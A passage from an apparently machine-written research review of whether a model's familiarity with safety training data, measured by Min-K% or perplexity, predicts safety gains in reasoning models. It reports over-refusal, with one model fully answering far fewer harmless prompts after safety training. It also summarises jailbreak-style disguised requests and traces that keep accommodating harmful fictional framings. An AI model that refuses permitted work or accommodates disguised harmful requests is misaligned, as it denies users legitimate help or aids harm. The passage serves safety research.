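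The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the examples in safety training for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide, but about half of the variation came from neither the pretraining data nor the safety dataset. The standard error of a single model's rate around the average for its recipe was 3.44 percentage points.

A swing of that size could not produce the gap between gains of 0.39 and 0.02, but it could easily produce the gap between Qwen3's 0.05 and Granite's 0.02. The relevant error is somewhat smaller than 3.44 points, because comparing one model before and after fine-tuning holds its pretraining run fixed. The part due to the order of the training examples works out to about 2 points, as large as Granite's whole gain. This is a rough guide, since the models were smaller and the test was different. Even so,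 one run per model is too few to rank small gains, and Jia and colleagues report no repeat runs of the supervised fine-tuning.

The rate of non-refusal varied much more with the safety data than between runs. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in their training mix with the same number from other public collections, including the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. For the main data recipe, the average rate of non-refusal fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Twelve models trained with that recipe on the original safety data had ranged only from 0.462 to 0.519. For two other recipes, the rate fell from 0.523 to 0.364 and from 0.521 to 0.382. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the new data would make the models more vulnerable.

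## Whether a Min-K% score shows that a model has seen the data

Jia and colleagues read STAR-1's low Min-60% score under the DeepSeek model partly as a sign that the model had memorized the dataset. Shi and colleagues designed Min-K% for a similar purpose, to find copyrighted books and leaked test questions in a model's pretraining data when the developer keeps that data secret. Later tests found that it does little better than guessing at this task. Memorization also can't explain the STAR-1 score, because the model came out before the dataset did. But a score that fails to detect training data may still measure familiarity, so these failures are only limited evidence against the familiarity explanation.

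### How researchers score a detector

Testing a detector requires texts that the model trained on and texts that it did not. The detector scores both, and researchers usually summarize the results with the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of seen texts that the detector flags against the share of unseen texts that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a random seen text as more familiar than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the unseen texts as more familiar.

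AUC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. An author who accuses a company of copying needs a detector that rarely flags text the model hasn't seen, so many papers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of the unseen texts, and measure the share of seen texts it flags, which would also be 1% if the detector were guessing.

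A detector can have a respectable AUC and still catch very few training texts at a low false positive rate. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on news articles. A detector that used only the average loss had an AUC of 0.742, but it caught just 2.0% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

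Shi and colleagues built a test set, WikiMIA, from Wikipedia pages about events. It contains 394 pages created after the start of 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data, and 394 from before 2017, which were very probably in it. Across five models, Min-20% had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity. On excerpts from books, with GPT-3 as the target, its AUC was 0.88.

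### Old pages and new pages

The seen and unseen pages in WikiMIA also differ in date, so a detector could do well by telling old text from new. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, checked this with the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a dataset whose training and validation texts are both public. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.7. On Wikipedia text from the Pile's training and validation splits, which differ only by chance, the AUC was close to 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile, and was near 0.4 on two of its sources, ArXiv papers and web pages.

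Maini and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's old pages with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split. The models had not trained on either set of text, so a membership detector should have scored 0.5, which is chance level. Min-K% scored 0.7, tending to mistake the older text for training data. Maini and colleagues conclude that such detectors pick up whether a model has trained on a concept, not whether it has trained on a particular sentence.

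Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier on word counts, without using any language model, and it separated the two halves of WikiMIA with an AUC of 0.99. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On the book excerpts the same method reached 0.94, helped by changes in how the texts format contractions. Min-K%'s AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA is therefore little evidence that it detects training data. It may still do so, but these datasets can't show it.

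Min-K% performs near chance on matched text. Meeus and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on six sources in the Pile, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.51 to 0.52 on the Pile as a whole, for models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues attribute this weak performance partly to the fact that pretraining goes through an enormous corpus about once, so a single passage has little effect on the model. In models trained on repeated data, detection improved with the number of passes. But detection can require a great deal of repetition. Meeus and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model with unique sequences planted in its training data. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.51 for sequences that appeared 10 times and 0.63 for those that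 appeared 1,000 times.

The other cause is that "unseen" text is rarely all new. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word runs in the Pile's held-out texts also occur in its training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for GitHub code. Held-out texts with little overlap are easier to tell from training data, but if only those are selected, word counts alone can separate the two sets. Meeus and colleagues found this in a version of the data with a strict overlap filter, where word counts gave AUCs of 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub. The filter had probably left mostly unusual texts.

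More recent results for pretraining data are not much better. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the average AUC of Min-K% over five models was between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the length of the text, and between 0.53 and 0.58 on paraphrases. On the shortest texts it did about as well as ordinary perplexity. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* still uses the score as evidence that the models it tests had mostly not trained on its questions, but Min-K% detects training data too poorly to support that conclusion or its opposite.

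### Fine-tuning data are easier to detect

STAR-1 is a fine-tuning dataset, and the results for pretraining don't carry over directly. Fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, so each example should leave a larger trace. Four recent papers have tested this on quite different material:

- Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, examined Llemr, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about patients' health records.
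- Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included half of the questions from six benchmarks, with responses from a stronger reasoning model.
- Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two larger models on news and encyclopedia text.
- Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, fine-tuned three models on factual questions and answers.

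The table gives AUCs. For Ilić and colleagues, the Min-K% column shows Min-K%++, a variant that first adjusts each token's log-probability for the model's other predictions at that position.

| Work | Unseen texts | Min-K% | Strongest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | Held-out questions | 0.51–0.52 | 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | Other half of the benchmarks | about 0.73 | 0.89 |
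| Ilić and colleagues, all weights trained | Same sources | 0.68–0.71 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Ilić and colleagues, LoRA | Same sources | 0.54–0.67 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Later facts and false answers | 0.82–0.90 | 0.90–1.00 |

Fine-tuning data are often much easier to detect than pretraining data, but Min-K% is rarely the best way to detect them. On the clinical model, Min-K% did worse than the average loss, which had an AUC of 0.54. At a 1% false positive rate, Min-K% caught about 1% of the training examples, the same as guessing.

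The high figures from Ranjan and colleagues are the least informative. Their unseen examples were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with wrong answers. A model may assign low probability to a wrong answer because the answer is wrong, whether or not the model has memorized the right one. They also describe their version of Min-K% as a percentile rank against a reference distribution, which differs from the original calculation.

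Unlike Min-K%, the detector that Ilić and colleagues propose compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. It measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token at each position where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. It divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. The detector focuses on wrong predictions because, by the 1 − p rule, training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave low probability, so most of the evidence that a text was used in training appears there.

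The baseline also prevents a text from looking "seen" just because it is easy to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text made of common words as training data.

Detection also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Ilić and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights on one set of news articles, their detector identified 82.6% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it identified 1.5%.

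A baseline also helps identify the training data of safety classifiers, which label conversations as safe or unsafe. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's confidence in the correct label with that of another classifier trained on different conversations. It focuses on borderline cases, where high confidence is more likely to come from memory than from general skill. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method recovered 19% of the conversations that one classifier had flagged for signs of distress, 3.5 times as many as existing methods alone. Because this result concerns the probability of a label, it does not support using Min-K% on the text of safe responses.

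The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Wang and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.73 on an ordinary instruction-tuned model that they had just fine-tuned on traces. A short period of reinforcement learning afterward made detection harder with almost every method they tried. When they started from a model that could already reason and fine-tuned it on benchmark questions with traces as a final step, nearly all detectors performed close to chance.

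Those tests used responses that the models generated themselves, because outsiders seldom have the traces a developer trained on. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on public collections of reasoning traces. Existing detectors failed when they had only the question but worked well when they also had the original response. STAR-1's responses are public, so training on them should be easier to detect. A model trained on STAR-1 would probably have a low Min-K% score on it, but a low score does not imply that the model trained on it.

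### Why the DeepSeek model cannot have memorized STAR-1

According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), DeepSeek released its R1-distilled models in January and May 2025. STAR-1 also dates from 2025, but DeepSeek had finished training this model before the dataset was published, because the paper that introduced STAR-1 reports fine-tuning the same model.

This rules out memorization of STAR-1's traces and answers, but not of its requests, which came from 18 existing collections. The model may well have seen some of those requests before. If a score includes the request's tokens, that exposure could lower the score a little.

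The size of the safety gain also points away from memorization, because training on memorized responses would have changed the model very little.

A more likely explanation for the low score is the shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The model had already been trained on other examples with the same phrasing and the same way of working through a problem. Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect when they fine-tuned reasoning models on half of a benchmark. The models also became more confident on the unseen half, which the researchers say is why the detectors failed. DeepSeek keeps its distillation data private, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles STAR-1. It could even include DeepSeek-R1's answers to some of the same requests.

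The comparison with Granite can't separate these possibilities. It effectively uses Granite as the reference model for DeepSeek's. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models for a detector of this type and found that most worked poorly. A good reference model should have trained on similar data without having seen the texts in question. Granite differs from the DeepSeek model in too many ways to be a good one.

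Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base for DeepSeek's 7B model, would be a much better baseline. The two models share an architecture and nearly all of their tokenizer. If STAR-1 is far more probable under the DeepSeek model than under its base, the difference must come from DeepSeek's changes to the base, mainly training it on DeepSeek-R1's output. If the two scores are close, the shared teacher explains little, and the low score is a trait of the Qwen family. The comparison requires no training, just one pass over 1,000 examples with each model.

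Developers of newer models could have trained on STAR-1, so the dates can't show whether those models have seen it. Maini and colleagues propose a method that tests a whole dataset at once. It runs many detectors on the suspect texts and on unseen texts from the same source. It uses half of each set to learn which detectors distinguish the two, then runs a significance test on the other half. With 1,000 texts, it distinguished training from validation data in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1, and it gave no false positives when both sets were unseen.

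STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, but a matched set of unseen ones would be hard to find. The obvious candidates are the 1,368 examples that also got full marks but were left out of the dataset. The researchers removed these examples from the most common categories and sources, so the two sets differ in content. A difference in their test scores could therefore reflect content rather than training, as happened with WikiMIA.

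### What a familiarity score would have to show

None of this rules out using Min-K% to predict safety gains. The score's tendency to react to similar text is an error for a privacy auditor, who needs to know whether a model trained on a particular text. But that tendency may be what makes the score useful to a developer choosing safety data, who only needs to know whether the model already assigns that kind of text a high probability.

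This reply is sound, but it leaves open which similarity the score reflects. On WikiMIA it was apparently the period in which the text was written, which was irrelevant to the researchers' question. On STAR-1 it may be DeepSeek-R1's conversational style, which could make the text easier to predict without making safe behaviour easier to learn. SafeChain's traces came from the same model family, and training on them did not improve the DeepSeek model's results on AttaQ.

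A useful score must at least rank models the same way under reasonable changes to the calculation, such as a different value of K. Wu and Cao call Min-K% less practical because its accuracy depends on that choice. Suppose that model A gives four tokens of a five-token response a surprisal of 0.1 and the fifth a surprisal of 4.0, while model B gives all five a surprisal of 1.0. By the average over all tokens, the response is more familiar to A (0.88 against 1.00). By Min-60% it is more familiar to B (1.40 against 1.00), and by Min-20% the gap is much wider (4.00 against 1.00). A ranking of models at K = 60 therefore means little until someone has checked it at other values. The ranking should also hold after correcting for tokenizers and checking the chat templates.

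The choice of examples is probably a smaller problem than their wording. Maini and colleagues saw AUC swing between subsets, but an average score over 1,000 responses should be steadier. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts that a model had trained on, and detectors then classed these texts as unseen, often more firmly than texts that really were unseen. Min-K% is especially sensitive to such changes because it uses only the least probable tokens. If familiarity with a kind of text is what matters, lightly rewording STAR-1 should not change how the models rank.

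The ranking must then match the safety gains on enough models to rule out luck. A meaningless score would put five models in the right order only once in 120 tries. Real data will not line up perfectly, and with ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a researcher tries six values of K and reports the best, the 5% risk of a false finding could rise to as much as 26%. Researchers can keep the risk at 5% by fixing K and the other settings on one group of models and testing the prediction on another.

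The score should also outperform simpler predictors, just as a membership detector should outperform word counts. The model's safety before safety fine-tuning and whether it learned from the same teacher that wrote the data are two readily available predictors. Either one alone puts the DeepSeek model and Granite in the right order.

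## Safe reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 compared with other sources

The DeepSeek model and Granite differed in starting safety, tokenizer and architecture, as well as in their link to DeepSeek-R1. A larger experiment removes most of those differences. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026; first version May 2025) fine-tuned four reasoning models on about 1,000 safe responses. They repeated the training with six kinds of response, some from DeepSeek-R1 and some from unrelated sources. Three of the models began with nearly the same attack success rate, so starting safety can't explain why some data helped one of them and not another.

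### Six kinds of safe response

The four models were DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen 7B and 32B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and s1.1-3B. The last is a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, which lost a lot of reasoning ability after training on stock refusals.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote three of the six kinds of trace. For the first, it received only the request, and the researchers kept the safe responses. For the second, they added an instruction from *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tells the model to look for legal and ethical risks while it thinks and to refuse clearly if it finds obvious ones. For the third, they wrote a stricter instruction that tells the model to refuse at once, not to look for another way to meet the request, to make no exception for fiction or hypotheticals, and to begin the answer with "Sorry".

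GPT-4o wrote two more kinds. One has brief reasoning about safety before the answer. In the other, the trace follows a template that lists eight categories of harm, with a yes or no for each, and ends with a decision. The last kind is a fixed refusal, with an empty trace followed by a one-sentence apology.

| Kind of response | Writer | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 566 |
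| Trace with the RealSafe instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 435 |
| Trace with the stricter instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 397 |
| Short trace | GPT-4o | 155 |
| Template trace | GPT-4o | 176 |
| Fixed refusal | None (one stock sentence) | 17 |

In the main experiments, every training set also contained 4,000 math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which averaged about 2,300 tokens. Math therefore made up at least 94% of the tokens, so all four models trained mostly on DeepSeek-R1's text, whichever safety data they received.

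The researchers tested each model on plain harmful requests and on two automated methods of disguising them, then averaged the three attack success rates. The reported rates for single attacks are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 requests per attack. If so, each average covers 150 responses, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of up to about six percentage points.

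### Three models with similar starting rates

The best evidence for familiarity comes from the unprompted traces. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Before | After unprompted R1 traces | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model (7B) | 63.3 | 38.0 | 40% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 60.0 | 36.0 | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 3% |

The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved by the same proportion despite their difference in size. Qwen3-14B barely improved, with a change of three responses out of 150.

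Qwen3-14B learned to reason from other models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the first reasoning examples for the flagship Qwen3 models came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the smaller models, up to 14 billion parameters, then learned from the flagships. *ThinkSafe* reports the same split, with SafeChain's traces making R1-distilled models somewhat safer and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B less safe.

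This is better evidence than the comparison with Granite. The starting rates match, all three models have nearly the same tokenizer, and there are two students of DeepSeek-R1 instead of one. But models with the same average can fail on different requests. *ThinkSafe* found that, before safety fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model gave harmful responses to 63.6% of the plain requests in StrongREJECT, and Qwen3-8B to only 4.5%. If Qwen3-14B is like Qwen3-8B, almost all of its failures were on disguised requests. For instance, if it failed on 5% of plain requests, it would have to fail on 87.5% of disguised ones to average 60%.

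In that case, data that mainly taught models to refuse plain harmful requests would have helped the R1-distilled models a good deal but taught Qwen3-14B little, however the data was worded. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen model, its failures on disguised requests were also the ones that hardly changed. So the comparison controls for how often the models failed, but probably not for how hard their failures were to remove.

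### Changing the instruction and the writer

Qwen3-14B had no general difficulty learning from DeepSeek-R1. Its attack success rate fell to 6.7% after training on responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under a safety instruction, compared with 58.0% after training on traces written without one.

The instruction may have made the traces more familiar to Qwen3-14B, since they were shorter and more direct, but this is much less plausible for the R1-distilled models. Those models learned from DeepSeek-R1's ordinary output, so the traces it writes without the instruction should be the closest match, and an instruction that changes how it reasons should make the match worse. The instruction also affected the wording of the traces. A model that Zhang, Loye and colleagues had trained on the stricter kind of trace wrote in one of its own traces that the refusal should start with "Sorry" as per the instructions,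 although the request did not include the instruction. Like STAR-1's references to a hidden policy, such phrases should be improbable for a model that has never seen the instruction.

The prompted traces nevertheless worked far better on the R1-distilled models too. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested models that other groups had fine-tuned from the same two starting models, which gives four datasets by one writer:

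| Data written by DeepSeek-R1 | Examples | Attack success, 7B | Attack success, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted traces | about 1,000 | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Traces with the stricter instruction | 1,000 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | 3.3% | 5.3% |

The other groups used their own requests and training settings, so the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. Still, the 38.0% and 4.7% results both come from fine-tuning the same model on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. A gap that wide means the content of the traces mattered much more than which model wrote them.

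Traces from GPT-4o, an unrelated model, worked just as well. Its template traces brought the DeepSeek model down to 4.7%, compared with 38.0% for the unprompted traces from the DeepSeek model's own teacher. Both kinds of GPT-4o traces were also easier to learn, working with lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data. Just 400 examples of either kind brought the DeepSeek model to 6.0% or less. If a model learned most readily from text it already assigned high probability, the teacher's long traces should have been easier to learn.

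GPT-4o's traces differ from DeepSeek-R1's in length and structure as well as in origin. For a fairer comparison, Zhang, Loye and colleagues kept the kind of trace fixed and replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. With unprompted traces, the attack success rate was 30.0% for Gemini's and 38.0% for DeepSeek-R1's. With traces prompted for safety, it was 14.7% for Gemini's and 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1's. Each gap is about 12 responses out of 150. The first gap could easily be chance (about 1.5 standard errors), while the second is harder to attribute to chance (about 2.3). Perhaps DeepSeek-R1 follows safety instructions more faithfully. The familiar source had no consistent advantage, and changing the source had a much smaller effect than changing the instruction had for Qwen3-14B.

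#### The effect on reasoning

*RealSafe-R1* makes a different claim for familiarity, namely that data from DeepSeek-R1 stay within the original distribution of its distilled models and so preserve their reasoning. The results fit the claim as far as they go. The DeepSeek model's average on five general tests was 55.7 before the training and 56.0 after it. Other abilities fared worse. On XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble dangerous ones, the share that the model fully answered fell from 90.0% to 9.6%. (Zhang, Loye and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 36.0% for the same model, so the size of this cost depends heavily on how one measures it.)

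But there was no comparison with another writer in that result. The later paper has one. It reports the DeepSeek model's average on two math tests and LiveCodeBench after training on three kinds of data, in two amounts:

| Safety data | 400 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| R1 traces, stricter instruction | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o short traces | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o template traces | 58.7 | 58.4 |

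DeepSeek-R1's traces came last with 400 examples and first with 1,000, which looks like noise. Reasoning performance was about the same when the researchers left the math solutions out of the training mix, so those solutions don't seem to explain why the model kept its reasoning ability in every run.

These experiments also help explain why training on GPT-3.5's answers to SafeChain's prompts had reduced the DeepSeek model's coding ability so much. Those answers were unfamiliar text to the model and lacked a reasoning trace, and either could have been the cause. GPT-4o's text is also unfamiliar but includes a trace. After training on 1,000 of GPT-4o's examples, the model scored 31.9 or 33.1 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.9 after training on DeepSeek-R1's. The missing trace was therefore probably the main cause of the earlier collapse.

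The starting model made a bigger difference than the source of the traces. Safety fine-tuning consistently reduced the reasoning scores of s1.1-3B but left those of the DeepSeek model largely unchanged. Zhang, Loye and colleagues suggest that this is because the R1-distilled models had already been trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, and the s1.1 series on only 1,000.

### Traces that waver

To explain why DeepSeek-R1's safe, unprompted responses taught so little safety, Zhang, Loye and colleagues looked for risky patterns in the traces and found five. These include traces that never address safety, go back and forth over whether to comply, add harmful details, or reach a conclusion that the final answer contradicts.

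The fifth and least obvious pattern is what the researchers call weak vacillation. In these traces, the model rejects the harmful core of the request but keeps looking for a way to satisfy its framing. For example, when a user asks for criminal advice in the voice of a reckless fictional character, the model rules out real instructions, then considers how to stay in character without giving any. The final answer may be harmless, so a safety classifier accepts it. But a model trained on these traces learns to keep trying to accommodate a request after recognizing it as harmful, a habit that disguised requests are designed to exploit.

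The researchers tested this explanation by removing the wavering traces from the training data, and the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. That is a large drop, given that the writer and style of reasoning stayed the same. Wavering doesn't explain the whole difference, since 21% is still well above the rate for the prompted traces, but four other patterns also contributed. The stricter instruction aims to prevent wavering as the traces are written, by forbidding DeepSeek-R1 to consider alternatives or fictional exceptions.

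Wavering is a particular problem for a familiarity score. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has probably learned to waver too, so it may assign a higher probability to a wavering trace than to a firm refusal. A developer who chose safety data by low perplexity could then select the traces that help least. This would fit with the fact that training makes only small updates on tokens a model already expects.

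Wavering alone doesn't explain why the unprompted traces helped the R1-distilled models more than Qwen3-14B. If it did, all three should have gained about equally little. Either familiarity also contributed, or the models' failures differed in the way suggested above.

### Refusals without reasoning

The models differed most in their response to the fixed refusal. The DeepSeek model's rate of unsafe answers stayed at 63.3%, while Qwen3-14B's fell to 1.3%. Qwen3-14B also lost some of its coding ability as a result.

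Familiarity with the format, rather than the wording, could explain this result. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*'s training examples for answering without reasoning, the request carries a flag that turns reasoning off, and the response begins with an empty trace. The fixed refusal also begins with an empty trace. Qwen3-14B could already answer after an empty trace, so on this explanation it only had to learn to switch to that mode when a request was harmful.

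The DeepSeek model, by contrast, normally reasons first. A model trained on fixed refusals either leaves the trace empty and refuses, or starts to reason as usual and may then comply. When Jiang and colleagues forced an empty trace on the DeepSeek model, it refused well, so fine-tuning must have failed to make it leave the trace empty. The mix of data may have contributed, because refusals made up only about 0.2% of the training tokens, and every math solution trained the model to begin with a long trace.

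Two results count against the format explanation. First, fixed refusals worked well on three of the four models, including the R1-distilled 32B model and s1.1-3B, neither of which is known for a mode with empty traces. Second, models with the same teacher can respond very differently. In *ThinkSafe*'s experiments with DirectRefusal's stock refusals, the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT didn't improve for the smallest R1-distilled model (82.1% before and 82.8% after), but it fell by about half for the 7B model and from 54.0% to 0.6% for the Llama 8B model. Some other property probably matters more than format, such as how easily a model can tell that a request is harmful before it starts to reason.

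Even where fixed refusals work, they can weaken a model's reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal without math data. Its safety rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. Whether such refusals survive later training is a separate question.

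### Measuring familiarity in the same experiment

Zhang, Loye and colleagues report no familiarity scores. Everything above about which data was familiar to a model is inferred from the data's source, which is a crude guide. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 may reason so similarly that DeepSeek-R1's traces are already quite familiar to Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o's template repeats the same eight categories in every example, so much of it may be easy to predict after the first few words.

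Six kinds of response and four models would give 24 scores. The researchers have released their data, the models are public, and no new training is needed. *ThinkSafe* has already measured the perplexity of several safety datasets under their starting models, so the procedure is feasible. All four models descend from the Qwen family, which avoids most tokenizer problems.

The score of the unprompted traces under Qwen3-14B would be the most informative. If it is much worse than under the two R1-distilled models, familiarity could still explain the 58.0%. If the three scores are close, familiarity can't explain it, and the difference must come from the models' failures or their earlier safety training. The scores within the DeepSeek model also matter, because the unprompted traces are probably the most familiar to it of the six kinds, yet only the fixed refusal improved its safety less. If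 the measurements confirm that these traces are the most familiar, high familiarity would go with a small safety gain for this model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The experimenter would need to report the surprisal of each response's opening tokens separately from the response average, because the success of a fixed refusal seems to depend on whether the model closes its reasoning trace immediately. The experimenter would also have to keep Qwen3's reasoning mode on. With it off, the chat template supplies the empty trace, so the score would not measure how likely the model is to close the trace itself.

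Scores alone could not separate familiarity from content, because the six kinds differ in both. Xie and colleagues came closer by having s1.1-7B rewrite existing safety data in its own words and then training it on the result, which should raise familiarity and keep most of the content. With STAR-1, average safety on three tests was 98.4% with the original text and 98.1% with the reworded text, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 40.7% to 44.1%. With R1-ACT, another safety dataset with structured traces, safety was 98.4% both times and reasoning accuracy doubled from 21.1% to 42.3%. Rewording improved reasoning but hardly changed average safety, which was already too close to 100% to improve much. Results were mixed on a fourth safety test, BeaverTails, where safety had more room to improve. Rewording cut the share of harmful responses from 17.1% to 4.8% with STAR-1 but left it at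 about 40% with R1-ACT.

The unprompted traces from DeepSeek-R1 could be much better. A researcher could sort them into decisive and indecisive groups, matched by type of request, and have each model reword both groups. Training each model on the original and reworded versions of each group would show how much of the safety gain comes from familiar wording and how much from decisive reasoning.

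## Perplexity and fine-tuning gains across a thousand models

In the largest controlled study in favour of familiarity, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 models on ten datasets. They found that a model improved more when the data already had a low perplexity under the starting model, and they call this a "Perplexity Is Key" law. The datasets cover general instructions, code, mathematics and classic language tasks such as reading comprehension, but not safety. The law also seems to concern which data suit a given model, while the STAR-1 results raise the question of which models suit a given dataset.

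### Ten datasets and 12 starting models

The models are all base models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and no prior instruction tuning or safety training. Four are mainly English, four Chinese and four Japanese. Harada and colleagues took 1,000 English examples from each dataset and put them into the same plain question-and-answer template, which avoids errors from mismatched chat templates. They trained each model for ten passes and tested it on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following.

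The study completed 1,059 of the 1,070 runs it started. That total includes runs with more data, runs on mixed data, two training methods, and models saved after different numbers of passes through the data. The main results use only ten of the 12 models, because the other two were evaluated under inconsistent conditions. Ten models and ten datasets make 100 combinations, so the evidence on perplexity probably rests on closer to 100 data points than 1,000.

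Lower perplexity went with larger improvements for many, but not all, of the models and benchmarks. The length of the training texts correlated only modestly with improvement. Topical similarity between dataset and benchmark had a still weaker correlation of 0.112, which was not statistically significant. Similarity was measured with BERTScore, which compares texts using a small language model.

Topic matters more than that figure implies. The two mathematics datasets clearly raised scores on the two mathematics benchmarks, and Magicoder, a code dataset, helped with coding. BERTScore may be a poor measure of whether a dataset teaches the skill a benchmark tests, in which case perplexity outperformed a weak baseline.

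Three of the ten datasets are parts of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, and these could account for much of the correlation. Training on FLAN made the models worse on most benchmarks. The main exception was Natural Questions, whose training questions FLAN includes. Many FLAN answers are a single word or phrase. A base model may assign such an answer a low probability because many other responses are possible. A model that learns to answer everything so briefly will also do badly on problems that need several steps. Recomputing the correlations without FLAN would show whether perplexity also predicts differences among the datasets that helped.

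The models that gained most were also those whose middle layers had changed most, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of familiarity. Familiar text pushes a model's weights less under the 1 − p rule, so low perplexity should go with small changes. Low perplexity and large changes can both go with larger gains if small pushes in a consistent direction add up while large, conflicting ones cancel out. A full-weight run had about 310 updates in which this could happen, compared with 20 to 40 in the STAR-1 experiments.

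### Datasets ranked within one model

Harada and colleagues describe their finding as a fact about data, namely that data with a lower perplexity for the base model lead to greater improvement. A correlation of that kind can be perfect within every model and still say nothing useful about which model will gain most from a particular dataset. Suppose two models train on the same three datasets:

| Dataset | Perplexity, model A | Gain, model A | Perplexity, model B | Gain, model B |
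|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Each model gains most from the dataset on which its perplexity is lowest, but on every dataset, the model with the higher perplexity gains more. Someone could therefore use low perplexity to choose data for model A, or a teacher to write that data, but using it to choose a model for dataset 1 would select the one that gains less.

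In Harada and colleagues' results, some models improved with almost every dataset and others hardly improved with any. The effects of the training datasets also varied more from model to model than the relations among the benchmarks did. Perplexity could explain why a model improves with almost every dataset only if its perplexity was unusually low on all ten, and the paper does not compare models on this.

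*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* comes with the fine-tuned models and their benchmark results, so the comparison would need no new training. For each dataset, a researcher could rank the ten starting models by bits per byte and compare the ranking with their gains. Llama 3 and the two models derived from it would make the cleanest test. Other groups had trained Llama 3 further, one on large amounts of Chinese text and the other on Japanese, and had added words from those languages to its vocabulary. The three models should split English text into tokens almost identically but differ in how recently they were trained on it. If familiarity drives the gains, the original should gain the most of the three from the English datasets, or at least from those on which its perplexity is clearly lower.

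### Models ranked by perplexity

Zeng and colleagues compared 50 one-billion-parameter model variants and found that perplexity ranked them worse than guessing. They also trained a predictor that combined two kinds of perplexity with three few-shot scores, which measure how well a model does a task when its prompt contains one or more worked examples. They trained it on 30 of the variants after fine-tuning, then used it to choose the better model in pairs drawn from the other 20. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method chose wrongly, averaged over 20 random splits.

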